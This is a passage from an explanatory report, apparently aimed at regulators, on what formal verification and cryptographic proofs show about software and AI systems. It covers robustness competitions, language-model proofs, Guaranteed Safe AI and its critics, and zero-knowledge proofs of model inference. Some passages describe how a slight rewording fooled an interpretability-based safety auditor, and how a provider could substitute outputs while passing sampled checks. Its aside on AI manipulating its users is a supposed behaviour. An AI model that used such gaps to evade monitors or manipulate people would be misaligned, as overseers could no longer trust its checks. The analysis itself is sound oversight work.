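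| How can I tell that my copy is the one you proved? | A hash that an independent laboratory has reproduced |
| What happens if an assumption fails or someone finds a bug? | A monitor with a planned response, and a public record of past bugs |

Amazon gave a model answer to the first and third questions in a 2024 talk on two widely used cryptographic functions. It claimed that running these exact bytes of machine code on two named types of processor gives the same result as the mathematical specification (AWS, 2024). The main assumptions are that the processor model matches real processors and that the specification and proof tool are correct. A customer can easily see that the proof doesn't rule out a bug in the program that calls these functions.

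Broad words such as "correct" and "secure" call for a second question about exactly what was proved. The supplier of SP1, a system for proving to others that a computer ran a program properly, announced that it had verified the "correctness" of certain instructions. A review for the Ethereum Foundation concluded that "soundness" was more accurate, meaning here that nobody can use the system to get a false result accepted. The review also separates the instructions an outside firm verified from those the supplier verified itself.

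It helps if the supplier uses terms consistently. Jolt's *Trust boundary and review guide* marks each piece of evidence as proven, checked, tested or trusted, and gives each term a fixed meaning. The developers of mlkem-native, another implementation of ML-KEM, publish a long document on the scope, assumptions and risks of their proofs. A supplier with a document like this has probably thought about what its proofs leave uncovered, while one that answers every question with "it's formally verified" probably hasn't, or would rather not discuss it.

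A buyer can also ask to see a proof fail. Someone changes a number in code that the supplier calls verified, so that the program gives wrong results, and asks the supplier to run the usual checks. If the checks still pass, either the specification doesn't cover that behaviour or nobody is running the proof. Such a change to the code that converts ML-KEM's data would have passed libcrux's proofs on the default settings in February 2026.

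## Judging proofs about AI systems

Many AI systems have no published standard that fixes the right output for every input, as a cryptographic library does. A driverless car, for example, may detect pedestrians with a *neural network*, a program that turns the numbers in a camera image into an answer through many layers of simple arithmetic. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the multipliers in this arithmetic, called *parameters*, until the network gives the right answers for a large collection of labelled pictures.

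Engineers train a neural network to recognise pedestrians because they can't write the rule themselves. To prove that the network recognises pedestrians, they would need a formula for which combinations of pixel values show one, including a pedestrian in a costume or half hidden behind a van. Nobody has such a formula, and if someone found one, the car could use it instead of the network. People who verify networks therefore prove other properties, and a regulator has to work out how relevant those are to recognising pedestrians.

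### Local robustness

The most common of these properties is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the answer. Suppose x is an image, written as a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, and f(x) is the network's answer. The network is locally robust at x, for a distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every position i

Computers usually store each colour value in a picture as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ε of 2/255 lets every value move up or down by two levels. People wouldn't notice the change, but a network can give very different answers for the two pictures, and attackers can search for such pairs. Testing can't rule them out because even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and with five permitted settings for each there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ pictures to try.

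A proof of local robustness doesn't show that f(x) is correct. A network that answers "pedestrian" to every image is locally robust at every image, for every ε. The proof also covers only the neighbourhood of the chosen image. If a supplier proves robustness for 1,000 photographs, the next image from the car's camera will almost certainly lie outside all 1,000 of these small regions.

### How the proofs work, and why depth makes them harder

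Each neuron in a network multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2a − b), where a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest possible sum is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, and the largest is 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, so the output also lies between 1.2 and 1.8. These two calculations prove that the output exceeds 1 for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

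A verifier can do the same for every neuron in the first layer and use the results as input ranges for the second, but the ranges soon become too wide. For example, let u be the output of the neuron above, and let a second neuron compute v = ReLU(a − b), which lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If the next layer computes u − v, the ranges give a result between 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 and 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. But u − v = (2a − b) − (a − b) = a, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1.

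The calculated range is five times too wide because it combines the smallest u with the largest v, and no single choice of a and b produces both. A verifier that used these ranges couldn't prove the true claim that the result always exceeds 0.8. The analyser that tracked the crossing's two lights separately raised a false alarm for the same reason. In a deep network, each layer starts with ranges that are already too wide and usually widens them further.

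Better tools keep track of how the values depend on each other. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains a common way to do this with *zonotopes*, shapes that consist of a centre and several directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Here, a = 1 + 0.1s and b = 0.5 + 0.1t, where s and t are between −1 and 1. Then u = 1.5 + 0.2s − 0.1t and v = 0.5 + 0.1s − 0.1t, so u − v = 1 + 0.1s, which gives the exact range, 0.9 to 1.1.

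Zonotopes lose precision when the input to a ReLU can be either negative or positive, because the function bends at zero and a zonotope can't represent that bend exactly. The verifier can then use a larger shape that includes every possible value, or split the problem into two cases. Splitting on thirty such neurons can require checking 2³⁰ cases, more than a billion, so a verifier may run out of time before it proves the property or finds a counterexample.

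### Distance and appearance

Even a successful proof relies on ε to measure whether two pictures look the same, and ε is a poor measure. If a camera movement shifts the picture by one pixel, white road marking may replace grey asphalt at many positions, changing the pixel value at each by 150 levels or more. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the second lies far outside any ε that verifiers normally use.

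Two pictures within ε of each other can also show different things. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat differs from the night-time background by at most 6/255 at any pixel, and ε is 8/255. Then one of the permitted changes removes the pedestrian completely. A network that is robust at this image must give the same answer with or without the pedestrian.

Researchers have tried to define neighbourhoods that reflect more meaningful changes to an input. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe one set of problems based on camera movements in a room. The movements are realistic in kind but tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another set, one network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the property to be proved is that a second network classifies them all correctly. These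 versions come closer to the range of images a person would call the same digit. However, the specification includes the trained network that generates the images, and the proof covers only the slanted digits that this network can produce.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

For years the standard example in this field was ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small neural networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, so engineers could write properties with a clear physical meaning. Early verifiers took seconds to days on each property and never finished some of them. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks within a limit of about two minutes each, so ACAS Xu no longer tests the limits of the best tools.

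*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 30 sets, with 3,618 questions about 553 networks that ranged from about 100 to 138 million parameters. The table gives some of the results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
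|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone stays stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Predictions for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | The predictions break physical limits by no more than a set tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Filter for messages to chatbots | 4,000 | Paraphrases get the same label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Robustness, ε = 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
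| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Robustness, ε from 1 to 15 levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | Robustness to changes in one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers aren't failure rates for products, since the people who propose the problems often leave out the easy ones. They show that a network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The tool proved every property of the largest network, though there were only 18. It left more than a third undecided for transformers (the type of network inside language models) that were about 2,000 times smaller. The most worrying result for driverless cars is the one for traffic signs, where no tool proved any of the 45 properties and at least 36 are false.

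The most useful properties to verify are those of the drone and the power grid. Engineers know the equations for how a drone moves and how electricity flows, so they can specify what the neural network must achieve, not only that its answer must not change. The drone proof, however, replaces the equations with a small neural network that approximates them, so it applies to that approximation.

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this *certified training* reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include networks trained to classify small photographs. With ε at 2/255, one of them classified 84% of the photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove it both correct and robust for 66%. With ε at 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove it correct and robust for 35%. A regulator who demands a larger ε may therefore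 get a car that misses more pedestrians in ordinary camera images.

#### Whether to believe "verified"

Most of these tools don't produce a proof that a separate program could check, so the user has to trust the verifier itself. Ladner and colleagues describe checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer.

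The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so they accept a tool's report that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. For the small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while the winner could prove only 123. The results don't show whether ACT was better at these problems or had a bug, because the proposers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. They warn that this set may not expose faulty verifiers.

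Another tool, SobolBox, searches for failures by sampling. It reports that a property holds if its estimated range of outputs contains no failures. Its developer describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound", meaning they aren't proofs. The tool still got full marks on 60 questions about a controller for taxiing aircraft, 59 of which it answered with "holds". A supplier could truthfully say that such a tool had "verified" its network.

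Rounding causes a further problem because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while computers round them when they run a network. On a set of 50 properties about cruise control, the winning tool proved 34 and refuted 16, while two other tools refuted 17. The tools therefore disagreed on at least one property, but no tool lost points. The rules allow such a disagreement if the counterexample works only within a tolerance of 0.0001.

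An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote most of the second-place tool, Vibecheck, over two months under the direction of two researchers. None of Vibecheck's answers were marked incorrect, which is good evidence from testing, but nobody has proved that its code is correct.

### Language models

Verifying a language model is much harder, partly because it has so many possible inputs. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, works with 50,257 different pieces of text called tokens, which can form about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would have to try every sequence in the worst case. It can do better only if someone describes the set of inputs compactly, for example with a grammar.

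According to the same paper, a general limit on a model's sensitivity doesn't solve the problem. If each of 12 layers can at most double a difference between two inputs, the whole model can multiply it by at most 2¹² = 4,096. That bound is valid but probably far too pessimistic, because a real input is unlikely to produce the worst case in every layer. A model trained to have a low limit also couldn't make the sharp distinctions between tokens that some tasks require.

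Local robustness can only just be certified for models of GPT-2's size. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports tests of whether GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. At a distance of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. It had certified 54% with a smaller safety factor, but the larger one was needed to eliminate unsound results. Because the safety factor was chosen this way, the certificates look more like the results of a careful experiment than proofs.

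In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use a neighbourhood that is easier to understand. They build a region containing the numbers that represent all the synonyms of each word in a sentence. Current verifiers can't follow this region through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff verify one layer at a time. The property is also often false, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases. This may not always be a fault, because synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing.

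Ladner and Althoff study a tool that safety auditors may rely on. Since nobody can read a model's internal numbers, researchers train a simpler network to imitate a layer and label its features in plain words. In one example, an auditor would block a request because the active features concern growing a pathogen. After a slight rewording, the features describe workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through. Ladner and Althoff can prove an upper limit on how far the imitation strays from the real layer, and special training reduced this limit by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Yet when they took the 20 strongest features for a sentence, they could prove for only two or three that the feature would remain after the permitted changes, so an auditor shouldn't treat the labels as a guarantee.

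In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues discuss how far verified networks are from the ones people use, and note that newer language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. No proof available today establishes that such a model is truthful or harmless, and it's hard to say what formula it would have to prove.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

One response is to leave the network alone and prove something about its effects. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose this approach for AI systems that are highly autonomous or work where mistakes are dangerous. It has three parts:

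- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

An AI might choose the timings for the pedestrian crossing. The world model would cover how fast people walk and how cars brake. The specification might require that the chance of a car and a pedestrian being on the crossing at the same time stay below one in a billion per cycle. A program called a *gatekeeper* would then put a timing plan into use only if it came with a valid proof that it met the specification. Nobody would have to understand the AI, and if it proposed a dangerous plan, the gatekeeper would not approve it.

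Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a bolder case in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023), where AGI means AI with general human-level abilities. They want proofs to extend to physical machines. Their examples include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't produce certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Sensors would detect tampering and erase the secret keys a machine needs to operate.

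#### Objections about the physical world

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names two critiques as the most substantive, one by Andrew Dickson and one by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library.

Dickson argues that a proof applies to symbols, and that nobody has accurate enough symbols for the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they didn't prove that the rover would land. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and according to one analysis, software accounts for around 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

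Biology is harder still. In 2022, a leading simulation of one very simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson concludes that we can't expect a proof that a new DNA sequence is harmless to people, and that even a perfect model would need measurements of the body that nobody can make. AI might help find proofs, but Dickson sees much less evidence that it will soon supply the models and measurements.

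In the 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the three-part proposal moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into asking directly what could go wrong and why. The talk also argues that networks with even a few billion parameters are far too large to verify, and that proofs that ignore rounding don't apply to the real network. The 2026 competition supports both points, since its largest network had 138 million parameters and rounding alone produced opposite answers.

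#### Replies

Some of the disagreement comes from reading the proposals too broadly. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on a British programme that grew out of these ideas, replied to Dickson that a safety specification may set a limit on the probability of harm and doesn't have to rule harm out entirely. This is a fair correction, although a proof that the probability is below one in a billion depends on the world model as much as a proof that it is zero.

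DNA synthesis is a similar case. Hatfield-Dodds describes Tegmark and Omohundro as asking for a proof that DNA is safe for humans, which would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". But Tegmark and Omohundro's example is only a machine that can't make certain pathogens. Software can compare an order with a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers could prove that it never passes an exact match to the synthesiser. That proof wouldn't need a model of the human body, but it also wouldn't protect against dangerous sequences missing from the list, which are presumably what worries biologists most.

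Defenders have also appealed to Gödel's completeness theorem, which shows that every statement that follows from a set of axioms can be proved from them. The theorem doesn't answer the objection, because the critics doubt that anyone can write down the right axioms about bodies, minds and societies.

A more promising reply is that a world model needn't be exact. It can include possibilities that never occur, as abstract interpretation does, as long as it includes everything that can happen. But a model that includes too much may rule out every useful plan. For the crossing, we could safely assume that people walk at any speed from zero upwards. But someone with a speed of zero never reaches the far kerb, so the only plan we could prove safe would hold the cars at a red light for ever. A usable plan requires assuming a minimum walking speed, and some people will be slower than that.

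One critic, commenting on the reply to the critiques, called it "risible" to expect models that are both safe and useful in this sense. Another asked how anyone could build such a model of human psychology, since the defenders want the approach to cover AI systems that may be able to manipulate the people who talk to them. I haven't found a convincing answer to this.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

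The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Dalrymple launched it in 2024. The original plan was to use advanced AI to control systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and so build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

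In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped a planned phase of the programme's machine-learning research because ordinary commercial progress would probably supply many of the required abilities anyway. It moved the £18 million for that phase into tools for modelling and proof. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

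According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems but let the existing ones finish. One of the existing projects produced mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains after interviews with more than 80 people in the industry. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to prove properties of real software and hardware, including software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

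ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the political situation, so the change doesn't show that Dickson was right about modelling the world. Still, the programme has moved towards the use of formal verification that its critics like best. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but warns that this can't replace work on the safety of AI itself, because ordinary programs can't do everything that trained networks do.

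Ammann also accepts Dickson's point that someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in front of them. A person who uses a chatbot over the internet, for example, can't see which network produces the answers.

### The network, the software around it, and code that an AI writes

A regulator who hears that an AI product is "formally verified" should ask what the proof is about.

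| Object of the proof | Example of a property | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network that processes images or text | The answer stays the same very close to chosen inputs | Whether the answer is right, and almost all other inputs |
| Small network that controls a machine | The machine stays within stated limits | Whether the equations match the machine |
| Software around a network | No refund exceeds £50 | Whether the network approves the right refunds |
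| Code that an AI wrote | The program meets a published standard | The specification, the tools and any code without a proof |

Proofs about the software around a neural network can be strong because they need no assumptions about the network. Suppose a shop lets a language model answer complaints and offer refunds. A short ordinary program receives each offer and blocks any refund over £50. Engineers can prove that the program never pays more than that, whatever text the model produces, because the proof covers every possible input. The proof still holds if the shop replaces the model, provided that every payment still goes through the program.

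The usual search for bad cases applies here too. A fraudster could persuade the model to grant 10,000 refunds of £50 without violating the property, so the shop also needs a daily limit. Some properties can't be enforced this way. A program can check the size of a refund, but it can't check whether the customer deserves it without information that only the model or a person can supply. The ethical rules in *Formal Raising* have the same weakness because they depend on an outside description of each action.

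In a driverless car, the surrounding software could enforce the RSS following distance. If radar measures the distance, a proof that the car brakes in time doesn't depend on the camera network, but if the camera network measures it, the proof's guarantee holds only when the network detects the car in front. Dolcetti and colleagues point out more generally that verifying each component isn't enough, because the interactions between components can also fail.

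Code that an AI writes is the easiest of the three to judge, because a proof checker applies the same rules to it as to any other code. Someone independent still has to examine the specification. Such a proof doesn't make the AI itself any safer, and a supplier who uses it to advertise "verified AI" is misleading its customers.

For a regulator today, proofs about ordinary code are the most usable evidence, whether the code surrounds a network or came from one. Proofs about small controllers can also be useful where engineers know the physics well and can measure whether the real machine behaves like the model. Local robustness results for images are better treated as unusually thorough tests of particular photographs. The supplier should state ε, how it chose the photographs, and for what share of them the verifier proved robustness, disproved it, or reached no conclusion.

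Whether the network recognises pedestrians still has to be tested statistically. Suppose it misses one pedestrian in 10,000. The chance that it misses none in n independent tests is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 30,000. A supplier therefore needs roughly 30,000 tests without a miss to claim, with 95% confidence, that the network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. The claim holds only for streets, weather and people like those in the tests.

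## Proving a property without disclosing the system

Someone who doubts a proof can ask to see the specification, its assumptions and any unverified code. Many operators refuse, sometimes for good reasons. A tax office that publishes its rule for choosing whom to audit helps tax cheats avoid an audit. A bank's scoring model is a trade secret, and the applications it scores contain personal data. Publishing the audit rule may not satisfy people anyway, because, as Kroll, Huey and colleagues point out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), someone who has read it can still wonder whether the office applied it in her case.

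Cryptography partly solves this problem by letting the operator keep the system secret while proving a particular statement about it, such as "the program we committed to in January produced this decision from your application".

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The operator first publishes a *cryptographic commitment*, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a document in a sealed envelope. The operator can make one by adding a long random number, the opening key, to a file and publishing the hash of the two together. Nobody can work out the file from the hash, and the operator can't later produce a different file that matches it. The key matters when the file has only a few possible contents. Without it, if the file contained just "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.

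The operator opens the commitment by handing over the file and the key. Until then, nobody else can tell whether the committed file is a sensible program or gibberish. A court can assume the worst about an operator who can't open a commitment, but it may not do so until years after the decision.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The operator commits separately to the decision rule, one applicant's data, and the decision. It then proves that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision. The checker sees only the three commitments and the proof.

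Such a proof covers a single run, while formal verification covers every run of a model. The single-run proof does show that the run happened as described, which a proof about a model can't do.

### How the check works

The operator's software first turns the run into arithmetic, much of it very long sums. *Sumcheck*, a method used in many of these proofs, lets someone check a sum without adding it up. For example, the operator might claim that the values of f(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 9.

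1. The operator adds up over y only and sends the result, g(x) = 5x + 2. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 7 = 9.
2. The checker picks a random number, say 10. Since g(10) = 52, the operator must now show that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 52.
3. The operator sends h(y) = f(10, y) = 32y + 10. The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 10 + 42 = 52.
4. The checker picks another random number, say 4, and confirms that h(4) and f(10, 4) are both 138.

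Suppose the operator had claimed 10. It would have needed a different line in the first step, such as 6x + 2, which gives 2 + 8 = 10. Two different lines meet at most once, and these meet at x = 0. Unless the checker picks 0, the operator has another false claim to defend in the next step. In the last step, the checker compares the claim with f itself. Real systems choose from so many numbers that the chance of a lucky pick is negligible. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

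In a real proof, f contains secret data, so the checker can't calculate f(10, 4) alone. The operator sends the value with a proof that it matches the commitment, and masks what it sends with random numbers to keep the data secret. To avoid exchanging messages live with the checker, the operator's software derives the checker's "random" numbers from a hash of everything sent so far. Mistakes in these steps can let false proofs pass verification, as researchers found in Swiss internet voting.

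### A visa lottery that applicants can check

The United States runs an annual lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas. A computer puts the applicants from each region in random order, and a formula determines how many to take from the top of each list. Some applicants suspect the government of choosing the winners. That suspicion can endanger winners, because people at home may take a visa as evidence of secret collaboration with the United States.

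The State Department couldn't publish everything about its visa lottery because applicants don't want others to know they applied. No one could repeat the draw either, because the program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and a second run would give different winners. Kroll and colleagues propose using a *seed*, a short random value from which the program calculates all its random numbers. Anyone with the program, the applications and the seed can then repeat the lottery exactly.

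Whoever controls the seed controls the lottery, so it should combine numbers from several sources. A redesigned lottery could run like this:

| When | What happens | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Before applications open | The department publishes commitments to its program and to a random number of its own | Changing either one after seeing who applied |
| After applications close | It publishes a commitment to every application | Adding, removing or editing entries after the draw |
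| At a public ceremony | Outsiders draw a second random number, and the two numbers together form the seed | Choosing the seed alone |
| With the results | The department publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, applications and seed give these winners | Announcing different winners |

The department must choose its number before the ceremony, because an official who chose it afterward could pick one that makes a friend win. If one applicant in 100 wins, trying about 100 numbers would usually be enough to find such a number, which a computer could do in moments.

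An applicant can check that the department committed to its program before she applied, that it used the same program for everyone, and that the proof is valid. If the department gives her the opening key for her own entry, she can also check that it entered her details as she wrote them. She learns nothing about the other applicants. If she wins, she can show that she won by chance.

If somebody sues, a court can order the department to open the commitments. The court's experts can then read the program, compare it with the immigration statute and rerun the lottery. The design doesn't prevent the department from inventing applicants before the draw and giving their winning places to people it favours. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest borrowing methods from secure voting, though they call the problem technically difficult.

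### Proofs about neural networks

A company can commit to the parameters of a neural network in the same way and then prove what the network did. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, because the proof has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose tool that took about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for a language model with 7 billion parameters.

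Proving has since become much faster. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 0.02 seconds per token. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, survey other systems, including DeepProve, which proves whole replies from small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a test of zkLLM, an earlier system for larger models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes how a company can prove that its secret model reaches a claimed accuracy score on text that an auditor chose.

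| System | Parameters | What it proves | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | 124 million and 270 million | A whole reply | 0.3–0.9 s per token | 1–3.7 s |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | A score on 512 tokens of text | 131 s | Under 0.5 s |
| Sable | 32 billion | A whole reply, with up to 4,096 tokens in all | 92.5 s | 19 s |

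These figures come from different machines and security levels, so they indicate rough scale but don't support a ranking. The time for *zkLLMPoT* is an estimate, summed from separate measurements of each type of operation. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. They leak a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal secret weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

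#### Fairness

One way to prove that a secret model is fair is to prove its decision for every person in a dataset and compare the groups. This is slow, and the result may not hold for other people. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's parameters and summary statistics about each group. Suppose a score is 0.5 × income + 0.2 × years in work, in suitable units. If two groups' averages differ by 0.4 for income and 0.1 for years, their average scores differ by 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.22. Calculating this from the averages doesn't require any individual's data.

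A neural network doesn't simply add up its inputs, so Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on the difference using two measures, how far people differ from their group's average and how much each layer can magnify a difference. They proved this limit for a secret network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. They estimate that an earlier method would need about four days for a network with 62,000 parameters.

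The result concerns *statistical parity*, which compares how often each group gets a favourable decision, so it doesn't show that error rates are equal. It also depends on the summary statistics matching the people who apply. Census figures for a whole region may poorly describe a particular bank's loan applicants.

#### What a proof of a reply covers

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system for checking whether a reply came from the model a company advertises or, for example, from a cheaper one that a routing service secretly substituted. Solberg reports that FlashProve handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters at about 111 tokens per second on one processor, and hides the weights. Its developers proved the protocol sound in Lean but only tested the programs that carry it out, so the formal verification does not cover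 those programs.

By default, each FlashProve proof checks only the one token that the model rates most likely to follow a given text. An optional mode checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Neither mode shows that the reply is complete, because a reply that the company cuts short passes as a complete, shorter one. Sable's proofs do cover where a reply should stop.

Both systems' proofs also apply to a modified model. Companies normally run language models with rounded decimal numbers, and the result can depend on the hardware and on which requests the computer handles together. Proofs need exact arithmetic, so researchers convert the model to whole numbers. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model ranked a different next token first than the original did at 13.7% of positions in one test. Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the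 originals on two standard exams. A company can serve the whole-number version to its customers, but if it serves the original, the proof doesn't cover the model they use.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the original model unchanged and checking random pieces of its calculation, with an allowance for rounding. If a share σ of the work is bad, k random checks miss all of it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. For σ = ½ and k = 20, this is about one in a million. Smaller amounts of cheating are harder to catch. Song acknowledges that at the default settings, a company could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Stricter settings need more checks and more computation.

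### What a valid proof leaves open

Kroll and colleagues call decisions *procedurally regular* when they are made under rules that were announced in advance and applied consistently. A bank that refuses everyone from one postcode can meet this standard. The bank could also prove that its secret rule passes a public test, such as giving the same answer when a program reverses the applicant's gender. But someone has to choose the test, and fairness is hard to define. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools can't prevent discriminatory outcomes on their own, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code.

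The committed program may also contain a mistake. In the visa lottery for 2012, programming errors led the State Department to announce the wrong results. A zero-knowledge proof would still have passed, since the faulty program did produce those results. The lottery's rules are public law, so engineers could write them as a specification and use formal verification to prove that the program follows them. The zero-knowledge proof would then show that the department had used that program.

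Neither kind of proof can detect false data. If a clerk enters an income of £2,300 instead of £23,000, the program will correctly refuse the loan and the proof will be valid. The applicant can find the error only if she can see what the clerk entered.

A bank could prove that one model is fair and then use another. Some American election offices have similarly installed updated software on voting machines in place of the certified version. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe a second step, in which each customer gets a proof that the committed model made the decision about her. Without this step, a fairness proof shows only that the bank owns a fair model. Customers should also compare their commitments, because a bank could otherwise commit to a different model for each person.

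### Letting a regulator look in confidence

Solberg found that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, although it costs only 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Instead of relying on a proof of every decision, a regulator could inspect the system under a duty of confidentiality and rerun a random sample of decisions.

Suppose a bank has made 100,000 decisions, and 5% of them differ from what its approved model would have decided. If the regulator reruns the model on 100 decisions chosen at random, the chance that none of the differing decisions is among them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This takes 100 runs of the model, while proving every decision would take as much computation as four or five million runs. The bank should commit to each application and decision when it makes the decision, so that it can't alter its records before the inspection. If the model's results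 vary slightly between computers, the regulator has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

An inspector who reads the code can notice something no one thought to check for, such as the rule about postcodes, and ask why it is there, whereas a zero-knowledge proof establishes only the property that someone specified beforehand. But inspection requires the public to trust her competence and independence and the bank to trust her with its secrets.

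A security chip that attests to the software it runs is another option that requires little computation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) recommends this for AI systems that assess grant applications, on the grounds that zero-knowledge proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters still required too much computation. Sable and FlashProve have since weakened this argument.

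For a bank or a hospital, commitments combined with confidential inspection are probably the best value, provided the regulator is independent and has the staff to do it. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth using when people distrust the inspector as well as the operator. An applicant who thinks the American government rigs its visa lottery won't be reassured by an American government auditor, but she can check a proof on her own computer or ask someone she trusts to do it.

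## Accepting proofs as evidence for regulatory approval

Regulators usually approve a product by checking it against a standard. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, define certification as an independent body's decision on whether a system complies with the rules, and they describe it as a legal assessment more than a scientific one. Many software standards grew up around tests and reviews. A supplier with a proof therefore often wants the regulator to accept it in place of some of those tests, and the regulator has to settle four questions first:

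- Is the method sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it may not?
- Has anyone checked the tool that produced the proof?
- Does the model match the product? Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, call the step from a formal model to the program code the "last link", and list it among the field's unsolved difficulties.
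- Which tests does the product still need?

### What aviation accepts

Aviation has worked out the most detailed answers. Its software standard, DO-178, sets objectives rather than telling a company how to write software, and the number of objectives depends on how much harm a failure could do. At Level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, the 1992 version (DO-178B) had 66 objectives, according to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011). That version mentioned formal methods only as an alternative, and the applicant had to convince the authority to give credit for them.

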